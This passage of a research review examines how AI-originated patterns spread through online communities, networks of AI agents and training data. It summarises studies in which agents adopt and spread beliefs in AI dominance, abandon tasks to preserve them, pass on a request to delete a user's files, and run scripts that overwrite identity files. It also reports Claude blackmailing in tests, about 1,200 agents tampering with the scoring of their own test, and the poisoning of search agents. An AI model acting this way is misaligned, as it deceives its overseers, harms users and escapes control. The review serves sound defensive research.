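A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because r/Incels had been growing quickly, so by the time of the ban its trend line was well above its average for the whole period.

Posts per user rose mainly because less active people did not move to the new site, rather than because the bans made members more committed. The researchers matched people who used the same name on Reddit and on the new site. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, but after the move the typical one wrote only 57 percent as many posts as before in the Trump community and 69 percent as many in the other.

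The Trump community became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favorite targets, such as leftists, the share that software classed as toxic rose by 42 percent relative to its earlier average. Since total posts fell by 55 percent, the number of toxic posts about these targets probably fell by about 36 percent, or more if members also mentioned the targets less often. In the other community, toxicity did not change significantly. A smaller group can still do more harm if its remaining members plan harassment or violence, which a count of toxic posts would not show.

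Both communities had leaders who organized the move, and both went to public websites. The researchers chose them partly for this reason, since a community scattered across private channels would have been much harder to study. The sample therefore leaves out communities that collapsed after a ban or disappeared into closed groups. Private spaces can also help a community regroup. Members of r/Incels, for example, planned their move in Discord channels.

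For AI-originated patterns, the drop in newcomers is the most relevant result, because a pattern can't spread without new adopters. A ban on Spiral communities would probably reduce their reach in a similar way. It might do less to change the behavior of existing members because, unlike people who leave a political forum, they would still have a chatbot to answer every message.

### AI writing tools in small discussions

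One experiment did involve text from a language model. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 US participants in groups of five on a discussion site modeled on Reddit. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. A control group had no AI help. The other participants had one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o:

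- a chat window in which they could ask the model anything;
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or took a neutral position;
- feedback on a draft comment;
- ideas for starting a conversation.

All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chat window and 18.8 in the control group. The conversation ideas spread participation more evenly within groups. But participants gave more dislikes with every tool, and those with the chat window or the conversation ideas rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality. No tool improved this rating.

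The evidence on replies is less clear. The researchers report that people rated the replies they received lower with every tool except the ready-made replies, but in a regression that accounts for participants' backgrounds, only the conversation ideas had a clearly negative effect, of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The results are also less certain than a sample of 680 might suggest, because members of a group influence each other and there were only about 27 groups per condition.

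The design of the tools affected which opinions people posted. The tool always offered both agreeing and disagreeing replies, and participants chose agreeing ones 48.6 percent of the time and disagreeing ones 21.4 percent. The researchers did not compare this with how often people agreed when they wrote their own replies. If such a tool does increase agreement, it could help an AI-originated pattern spread by reducing the objections that readers see next to it.

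Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI use lowered the quality of later comments by people who had not used the tool. This would be a kind of spread, but participants chose when to use the tools, so people who did and didn't use them may have differed in other ways. A more direct test would be to look for phrases that the model gave one participant and another later used without its help. Only 13 to 16 percent of comments in the chat condition directly overlapped with the model's text, so researchers would also have to look for ideas that people had put in their own words.

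### Differences between people and agents

Apart from the experiment with writing tools, these studies examined content made by people or did not separate AI content from the rest. Readers might treat AI text differently if they recognize it. In the groups with AI tools, participants suspected about 40 percent of the others of using AI, compared with 14 percent in the control group, where nobody had a tool.

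The results are even harder to apply to networks of agents. People scroll through a feed until they lose interest, which is one reason a song or post benefits from being at the top. An agent can read a whole page of posts at once, so position may matter less, unless it is instructed to answer the first few. People also tire of a message after a day or two, while an agent running on a timer doesn't get bored. But if the agent saves nothing, it may forget the message even sooner.

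Centola's participants may have waited for several buddies to join before they trusted the forum. An agent has no reputation among friends to protect unless its instructions or training make it act as though it does. People who are banned also lose an audience they have spent years building, while an operator whose agents are banned can register 50 of them on another site and give them back their old files.

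Replies may affect AI agents differently from people. New commenters at the Guardian were more likely to return if someone had replied to them. A Moltbook agent returns because a timer triggers it, so a reply can change what it writes next but not whether it returns.

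## Experiments with networks of AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers can read every message an AI agent receives and every file it saves. They can therefore measure how often contact with one agent leads another to adopt a pattern and pass it on, which nobody has been able to do on Moltbook. The most detailed experiments of this kind are in *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper uses "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads an agent to spread it to other agents.

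### Six agents on one project

The first setting imitates a small software team. Five agents take coding tasks from a shared queue, and they can edit files, run commands and send each other private messages. Each has its own memory file. A sixth agent starts with a prompt that gives it a belief and a drive to spread that belief. It has no coding tasks and can only send messages.

The researchers tried four beliefs. Two were mostly benign: concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were harmful: that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people.

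At the end of a run, the software warns the five coding agents that it is about to clear their context and gives them one last turn to save what matters to them. A language model then reads each memory file and scores it from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as adoption. An agent that retold a story about whales and passed it on would score only 1. To score 3, it would have to take up the cause itself, for example by starting a conservation project. The score therefore measures conviction better than copying, and it could miss a pattern that agents pass along without caring about it.

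The benign beliefs spread in nearly every model. The belief about AI welfare did not spread in DeepSeek V3.2 because the model failed to write to its memory file, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of ability. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers developed the harmful prompts on Gemini 3 Flash, so a prompt developed for another model might have worked better on that model.

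Adopting a belief could change what agents did as well as what they wrote. In one run, Claude Haiku agents planned software to translate whale calls and wanted to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. In another, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to preserve the belief in AI dominance on the machine. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents went as far as sending a command to the computer's cloud service in only one of 20 trials. However, agents that had adopted a harmful belief often discussed converting or "purging" the others, even when the first agent was not part of the conversation.

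### Why one intermediary stopped most of the spread

In the fully connected version of the team, the first agent could message all five others. In a second version, it could message only one, and that agent could message the remaining four. Adoption of the belief was low in the second version. The intermediary sometimes adopted it but usually failed to pass it on.

A belief inevitably spreads less when every path runs through one agent. In a hypothetical network of six agents, each agent adopts a belief with a probability of 0.6 when an adopter tries to persuade it. If the first adopter can reach all five others, it persuades three on average, even if they never discuss the belief with each other. If it can reach only an intermediary, which can reach the other four, the average number persuaded is 0.6 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 2. If the intermediary is less persuasive and succeeds with a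 probability of 0.2, the average falls to about 1.1.

The intermediary was probably less persuasive than the first agent, which had its instructions in front of it at every turn and nothing else to do. The intermediary had coding tasks and knew the belief only from messages. The researchers had also chosen their prompts for how well they worked in the fully connected team, where the first agent could do most of the persuading itself. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the network's shape with the effect of using prompts chosen for a different one. It still shows that a pattern can look contagious because one persistent agent reaches everyone, even when the agents it persuades hardly pass it on.

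### A chain of agents that keep only their files

The second setting tests whether a pattern can spread further. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, then lose their context but keep their own files, including a memory file and an identity file. The identity file matters more because the software inserts it into the system prompt whenever the agent wakes.

The first agent starts with the pattern in its identity file and meets several new agents in parallel. Those that adopt the pattern each meet new agents in the next round, and so on. At each step of the chain, the share of meetings that lead to adoption is an estimate of p, the adoption probability in the branching model. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that a pattern will tend to grow exponentially once each adopter meets more than 1/p other agents, which means R is above 1.

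They tested this with prompts that asked agents to carry out an action, such as saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency or running an unknown installation script, and to pass the request on. After a small drop at the second step, adoption rates stayed roughly constant along the chain. Where an agent stored the request made a large difference:

| Where the adopter stored the request | Share of adopters | Next agent adopted it | Adopter failed to spread it | Next agent did not accept it |
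|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/p rule, a request in the identity file would spread if each adopter met at least two new agents, while a request in another file would spread if each adopter met about six. Most failures of requests in other files happened because the agent woke up and overlooked or ignored the request. An agent on a social platform could likewise save an idea without passing it on. Preventing agents from editing their identity files would remove the more effective of the two routes.

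The rule assumes that every agent an adopter meets is new to the pattern. Once half of the agents in a network have adopted it, an adopter has to meet twice as many to find the same number of agents who haven't. The rule also assumes that adopters keep the pattern, but in the experiments they did not always do so.

### Drift and selection

A belief could keep spreading while its content changed. In one chain, a message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the idea that each agent should recognize the next. In another, the claim that AI depends on American civilization became a remark about depending on Linux and a common type of processor. The adoption rate did not fall as the original belief faded, because the researchers counted any content that an agent was likely to pass on as adopted. They measured the belief separately by asking each agent questions whose answers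 it would affect.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents mixed the new belief with the helpful character described in their identity files, and they retold it in their own words, often in a form that other agents found easier to accept. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less.

Other research suggests that repeated retelling tends to shift texts in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts down chains of models, each of which produced a new text from the one it received. Biases that are negligible in a single output can add up along such a chain and pull texts toward what the researchers call attractor states. The pull was stronger on toxicity than on length.

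A test of one reply could miss this drift. If each retelling closes 10 percent of the gap between a text and its attractor, one retelling changes little, but after 20 only about 12 percent of the gap remains (0.9²⁰). Two chains that begin with different texts could also end with similar ones.

The chain experiments also provide some of the evidence that Douglas's theory of persona evolution lacked. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four of the action requests through 20 steps and deleted every file except the identity file between steps. Altered versions of all four requests arose, and for two of the requests, some altered versions that survived to the end spread better in a new test than the original had. One successful change was a growing list of the agents that had passed the message on, like the list of names in a chain letter.

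Selection can therefore improve a self-spreading text within 20 steps, at least when the text has only one place to survive. Few Spiral personas are likely to have had as many as 20 ancestors.

### Which agents were susceptible

More capable models were not reliably safer. In the chain, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action requests as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though neither had adopted the belief in AI dominance when tested in the coding team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers placed a request in its identity file, it removed the text and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its identity file was blank. Sonnet and Gemini both objected to the self-copying itself, even when the requested action was harmless.

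The harmfulness of the content also affected how it spread in the chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues never saw a harmful ideology spread between Claude Haiku agents, but the same model passed on all four action requests, including one to delete a user's files, described as routine cleaning. A model may therefore refuse an openly harmful belief and still spread a harmful routine that looks useful.

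An agent's situation also affected adoption. Agents with a blank identity were more susceptible, and those with coding tasks were less so, mostly because agents that had adopted the request kept working on their projects and didn't pass it on. A strong personality gave little protection. For example, an agent told to talk like a pirate accepted a request in pirate language. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages and reduced adoption considerably.

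The best protection was a short paragraph in the identity file warning the agent that some ideas try to spread themselves, and telling it to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. With this warning in place, none of the action requests spread. The researchers tried more than 150 new versions of the requests on warned Claude Haiku agents, and none got past the first agent it reached. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the request from its own file.

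Stopping a pattern from spreading might not require warning every agent. If warned agents never adopt the pattern, it stops growing once their share is above 1 − 1/R. If each adopter meets ten agents and each meeting has a 0.5 probability of adoption, R is 5, so warning just over 80 percent of agents would be enough. Fewer warnings would be needed if warned agents also reverse earlier adoptions. This assumes that agents meet at random. An unwarned group whose members mostly talk to each other could still sustain the pattern.

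The warning probably works so well because every successful message in these experiments contained an open request to copy it. A habit like overusing the word "goblin" contains no such request. *Thought Virus* describes an even less visible kind of spread through subliminal prompting, in which seemingly unrelated text biases a model toward some concept. The researchers gave one of six agents such a prompt. In both network shapes they tried, the bias weakened as it spread but did not disappear. A warning about requests to pass something on gives an agent no obvious way to recognize this kind of influence.

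### The language of resonance and consciousness

The prompts in *Mind Viruses* often mentioned resonance, echoes and mirrors, described the agent as a carrier of memory or a node in a network, and set out solemn protocols. This style may have survived because it spreads well.

The evidence for that is weak. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared prompts that had spread successfully with new ones that the same model, Kimi K2.5, wrote without selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99 percent of the successful prompts and 96 percent of the new ones. Resonance appeared in 22 percent of the successful prompts and 29 percent of the new ones. When the researchers removed hints about memory loss from their request, 53 percent of new prompts still dealt with consciousness or persistence. Most of the other models they tried wrote in a similar style, though Llama 3.3 rarely did.

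The style therefore seems to come mainly from an association that many models have between self-spreading ideas and this vocabulary. It may still help beliefs spread somewhat. When the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts without these themes, harmful beliefs usually spread less well, with one clear exception, and the effect on benign beliefs was smaller. In another test, they strengthened the internal activity associated with the style in two models, and both became more likely to message another agent. But the prompts used to find that activity may also have differed in how strongly they urged the model to spread its belief, which could explain the result.

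This association could help explain why Spiral personas resembled each other, if conversations about a chatbot's survival bring out the same vocabulary. The style also appeared when nobody had asked for a self-spreading idea. When the researchers let six Claude and Gemini agents post freely on a private copy of Moltbook, the agents tended to post about consciousness, digital souls and continuity.

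### Conventions and tipping points

Agents can also settle on a shared habit without receiving instructions to spread it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

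All the agents in a group nevertheless settled on one letter, in most models within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 did so too. Some letters won more often than others, even when the agents showed no preference for them at the start. When choosing between Q and M, for example, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in the first round but 56.3 percent by the third.

The bias came from how the model responded to its history. After it had played M and then Q and failed to match its partner both times, it chose M 85 percent of the time. When the two letters were swapped, an unbiased model would have chosen Q just as often, but this one chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the group agreed on M. A developer who tested one agent without any history would have found no bias, so Ashery and colleagues argue that developers also need to test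 models in groups.

The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2 percent in a group that ran on Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent in a group that ran on Llama 2. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 percent. The models are hard to compare because the Llama 3 agents were in a larger group and remembered only three rounds. Within each model, though, the letter that groups favored was harder to displace than its rival.

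Who talks to whom also affects the threshold. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied networks of up to 100,000 agents. Running a live model for each would have been too expensive, so they used tables of how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible five-round history. In a network of 10,000 where a few agents had many contacts, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

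- 3 percent if the committed agents had the most contacts;
- 16 percent if they were in random positions;
- 35 percent if they had the fewest contacts.

That is 300, 1,600 or 3,500 agents. The best-connected agents in this game also took part in about 12 times as many rounds as the least connected, so they had many more chances to influence others. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false statements, which spread faster and further when they came from central agents and often stayed contained when they came from peripheral ones. A ranking system that gives a few accounts most of the audience may therefore reduce the number of agents an attacker needs, provided the attacker can get its own agents to the top.

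The shape of the network occasionally changed which word won. Agents based on GPT-4o nearly always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could interact with any other. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions.

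Fixed contacts made agreement up to 12 times slower, but they also let one group agree on a word, which the same agents never did in an open network. This setup is the closest these experiments come to a private space, though the result comes from one word pair in one model.

These games reward agents for matching, which limits how far the thresholds apply elsewhere. Agents on a coding team benefit from using the same file names, so a few agents that keep using different names might well change what the whole team uses. An agent on Moltbook gains nothing by adopting another's phrase, and because agents there rarely reply to each other, it may never find out whether others use the phrase.

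### Simulated social media

Another group of experiments uses language models to stand in for people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because experiments on real users are expensive and slow, and because platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. A simulation can compare several designs before anyone tests them on people.

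In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 simulated users. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey, and GPT-4o-mini decided what the user would post and repost and whom they would follow. A user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from others, chosen mainly for how often users had reposted them. Even on this simple platform, users formed partisan clusters, and 10 percent of posts received 90 percent of reposts.

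The researchers then made six changes, one at a time, and ran each version five times. The table shows averages across the runs.

| Version | Followers of the most followed user | Reposts of the most reposted post | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 203 | 243 | |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | More extreme users gained a larger advantage |
| Popular posts shown less | 132 | 121 | No change in partisan clustering |
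| More posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | More ties across parties, but slightly more unequal attention |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 | Users reposted and followed more |
| User biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Showing the newest posts first had by far the largest effect on popularity. This change applied only to the five posts from accounts the user didn't follow, but that was enough to break the loop in which reposts led to more views and then more reposts. The average number of reposts per post stayed at 1.1, so the change affected which posts users copied much more than how much they copied. For AI-originated patterns, this would mean that fewer become extremely popular, but not necessarily that users copy less overall. Smaller differences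 in the table may be due to chance, since every change lowered both maximums, even hiding biographies, which had little other effect.

Larooij and Törnberg made each change stronger than a commercial platform probably would, so they regard the effects as upper limits. Each simulated network also grew from nothing under its new rule. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that after an algorithm is turned off, people keep following the accounts they found through it, so changing the feed of an established platform could have less effect than in the simulations.

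The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that these simulated users respond to a new feed as people would. Larooij and Törnberg aimed to reproduce well-known general patterns rather than match detailed data from a real platform, and they found similar patterns when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other models. But very different processes can produce a pattern such as unequal attention. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, reproduced it among agents on a wiki with little more than a rule for copying what is visible. A simulation can therefore look realistic before a change and still respond wrongly to it. Agreement between models is limited reassurance, because they may share mistakes about people.

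Ashery and colleagues also caution that if groups of models develop biases that groups of people don't have, researchers need to take extra care before using the models to simulate human societies. The simulation is most useful for choosing which designs to test on people and for showing that a proposal can have side effects its supporters did not expect.

The objection is weaker for a platform like Moltbook, where the users are language models. A simulation of it would not have to imitate people's reactions, but it would have to include the agents' memory files, timers and instructions. The simulated users in Larooij and Törnberg's study had none of these, since they were meant to represent people.

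### From the laboratory to a working platform

Papadopoulos and colleagues came closest to a real platform with their private copy of Moltbook. They put a message designed to spread at the top of the feed, so that a new agent was sure to see it. If the agent saved the message, they cleared its context, added new posts and checked whether it would write a post that persuaded another agent.

No message that relied on text alone got that far, even when it asked for something harmless and the agents had blank identities. Some agents adopted the message, but they reposted it diluted with ideas from other posts, and the next agent to read it did not adopt it. The one partial success bypassed persuasion by getting agents to run a script that overwrote their identity files. It spread from one agent to the next about 60 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash.

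The researchers also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026. After removing the token posts, they found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread by being copied. The largest case was an invitation for agents to write in a certain community and repeat the invitation in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the copies. A few other agents joined in, but activity ended soon after the seven stopped, so the pattern had traveled one step at most. Posts about the Crustafarian religion lasted slightly longer after their main author slowed down, though people who had heard of it elsewhere may have prompted some of them. The search began with keywords, so it would have missed patterns that spread without an explicit request to repeat them.

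An attacker on an open platform may have little need for a message that copies itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so flooding the site with posts is easier.

None of these experiments includes both a feed that competes for agents' attention and moderators who remove posts. The copy of Moltbook guaranteed that each agent saw the message, so it tested adoption after exposure but not how much exposure a ranking would give. The naming games used fixed networks or random meetings, whereas a feed can connect an agent to different authors every hour. Warned agents sometimes acted like moderators by persuading others to delete a request, but no experiment let a platform delete posts or suspend accounts. There is therefore no laboratory evidence on whether displacement occurs among agents.

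The experiments also leave out the agents' owners. Researchers wrote the first agent's instructions and then let the run proceed, whereas an owner on Moltbook can step in at any time. An owner who notices strange text in an identity file may delete it or, if they like it, copy it into 50 other agents. Either action would change R without any agent persuading another.

Scale may matter most for patterns that seem harmless in a small test. A typical chain test had 20 meetings at each step. A pattern with a 5 percent chance of adoption per meeting would not be adopted in any of the 20 about 36 percent of the time, and the researchers could easily conclude that it does not spread. If a feed then showed it to 100 agents, an average of five would adopt it. Networks of that size already exist inside companies. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI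 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with the scoring of their own test.

The LessWrong post *frontier labs need an antimemetics division* proposes that testers introduce phrases, ideas and political positions into otherwise normal runs of large agent networks, including copies of Reddit and Twitter, and record which ones spread. To learn how platform design affects that spread, they would also have to run the same agents under different ranking and moderation rules.

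## Experiments on models trained on social media content

An AI-originated pattern can also reach a new model through its training data, without anyone pasting it into a chat. This is the slowest route, because a developer has to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. In the parasite theory, this route is analogous to infection through contaminated soil or water. Researchers have tested some steps of the route much better than others.

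| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People or agents post a model's output | Well documented |
| Ranking, votes and moderation affect which posts stay up and gain readers | Good experiments on people's posts, fewer on AI output |
| A developer collects the posts and keeps some of them after cleaning | Developers collect social media posts, but outsiders rarely know which ones they keep |
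| Training on the posts changes the model | Demonstrated, mostly with much higher doses than a normal training set would contain |
| The change survives the developer's later training | Conflicting results |
| Users of the new model meet the pattern and post it again | Mostly assumed |

A test by Marks and colleagues suggests that a model can reproduce ideas from stories about AI in its training data. They gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought in which the assistant tells itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips," a common example in stories of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. But people had been telling the paperclip story for many years, so the result doesn't show that a platform's ranking can put a pattern into a model.

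### Training on what an audience prefers

A developer could train a model directly on an audience's choices. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about 1,024 news articles. Twenty users with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose the post they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained each model on the winning posts and, in a second version, also on the users' comments.

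On new articles, the second version of Qwen beat the untrained model in 57.5 percent of comparisons. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, which is the 188.6 percent increase reported in the paper's abstract. In one post, it changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. Posts that encouraged harmful behavior became slightly more common in both models.

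Llama also became more popular with the simulated users, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Averaged over the two models, the rate rose only from about 4.7 to 5.2 percent. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less truthful, but it didn't do so in both models. El and Zou compared the simulated preferences with those of real people only in a separate sales task, where people chose the trained model's text 56.2 percent of the time.

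The experiment also had no feed ranking, since every simulated user saw both posts. On a real platform, a post can get more likes because the feed showed it to more people, so a model trained on likes would learn from differences in exposure as well as from the audience's taste.

### Training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued training four small models on Twitter posts. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then trained the models again to follow instructions.

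The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better for science questions and long texts, but a higher risk score means the model followed more harmful instructions.

| Training posts | Science questions | Long texts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
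| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even training on the comparison posts made the model worse, and replacing a fifth of them with junk hardly changed its scores. The large losses came when the share of junk was higher. The model's most common failure was answering without reasoning first, a habit it might well learn from short posts.

When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the junk posts lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to the comparison posts and raised the risk score by only 6.4. When they selected by length alone, the junk posts lowered the science score by 10.0 points and raised the risk score by 28.6. Most of the increase in risk in the main experiment may therefore have come from short posts rather than popular ones.

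Further instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk did not fully repair the damage, and the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions. The experiment tested the models' abilities and character, but not whether they copied particular phrases or personas. The posts dated from 2021 to 2023, so people probably wrote most of them.

### Text about how AI systems behave

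Posts about AI might affect a model more specifically, by teaching it how an AI is supposed to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. For two versions, they added AI-written articles, stories and other documents in which an AI behaved badly in one version and well in the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. For another version, they removed most text about AI.

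Each model then chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers, in thousands of scenarios. The added documents dealt with the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
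| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on filtered data is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But each version was trained only once, and the filter removed both favorable and unfavorable text about AI. Extra stories about bad AIs had a small effect. Stories about good AIs had a large one, and only that effect carried over to other scenarios.

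After later training for helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on text about good AIs still chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent). The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target.

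OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger test. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the documents had the expected effects, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, training on documents about good AIs or bad AIs mostly led to similar behavior, at least as good as training on neither. In agentic tasks, the averages showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that both kinds of documents may simply make the model more aware of AI misbehavior as a subject. They left out safety training, so a commercial model might respond differently.

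In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic think that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests because its safety training had not covered such situations, so it relied on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text. In one of their tests, a Claude model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the improvement survived further training. The researchers consider science fiction the most likely source of the model's bad expectations about AIs, but they inferred this rather than tracing the behavior to particular texts.

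The conflict with OpenAI's results may come from differences in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used many documents about Claude itself, while the OpenAI team used stories about various AIs. The amount and kind of later training also differed.

Another experiment shows how easily later training can override what a model learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for imaginary trade routes. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13 percent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about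 it, so a developer who only questioned the model would have missed the change.

This suggests that a developer could use later training to suppress a Spiral persona that entered through training data, as long as the later training covers the situations where the persona appears. But later training doesn't always cancel the effect of earlier documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values because they were first trained on different documents.

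Spiral posts would also make up a much smaller share of a training set than the documents in these experiments. If 10,000 people, Lopez's highest estimate, each posted 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, they would produce a billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. Tice and colleagues used about 100 times that concentration. A low concentration could still be unsafe, because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can affect models of different sizes.

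### Posts written to influence chatbot answers

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a post without any new training, because its software puts the page into the model's context. Companies have a financial reason to take advantage of this. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products were using the subreddit to influence AI search engines. 404 Media first reported this on June 3 in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The subreddit had roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

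The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that AI agents generated the posts. But in the statement that 404 Media quotes, the moderators mention the companies' campaign and a flood of AI use as separate problems, so it is unclear how many of the promotional posts came from AI.

Moderators can see promotional posts but can't easily tell how much they change chatbots' answers. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this effect on agents that search the web and write reports. They altered the search results the agents received, without changing the real web, and the agents often repeated promotional text from pages that anyone can edit or comment on. Sites with user-generated content supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages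 that three freely available agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. Among commercial systems, such pages accounted for 12.1 percent of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent of those by OpenAI's equivalent.

Members of r/poison, a subreddit with 46,000 followers, post falsehoods to mislead AI systems rather than to make money. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

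People started these campaigns, so the posts are not necessarily AI-originated patterns, but a Spiral manifesto could spread the same way. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is conscious might get an answer that draws on one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. If it does happen, removing the manifesto could end its influence once search results update, but it wouldn't affect copies that a developer had already collected for training.

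### Filtering Spiral content from training data

According to CivAI, many Spiral manifestos are explicitly intended to get their ideas into the training data of later models. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez proposed that developers filter out such content. Filtering might keep later models from learning the personas' particular names, symbols and arguments.

Filtering Spiral posts out of training data could not have prevented the original wave, because GPT-4o was in use long before most of those posts appeared. Such a filter would also leave in place the older writing that probably leads models to talk about resonance and consciousness on their own. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues more generally against relying on filters. Its experiments with small models in an artificial world of chemical compounds suggest that unsafe behavior can emerge even from safe training data.

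How much filtering harms a model depends on how broad the filter is. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the model's average score on seven tests of ability fell only from 0.49 to 0.48. But a model that has never read about AI misbehavior may be worse at recognizing it. In their experiments, adding good examples worked better than removing text, and it didn't require finding every bad example.

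A narrower filter would still remove many harmless texts. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains Spiral material, and a filter removes 90 percent of these but also 1 percent of the rest. For every million documents, it would remove 90 Spiral texts and about 10,000 others. These mistakes would be more likely to fall on religious poetry, philosophy of mind and criticism of the personas, which use much of the same vocabulary. If the mistakes were random, losing 1 percent of the training data might not matter much.

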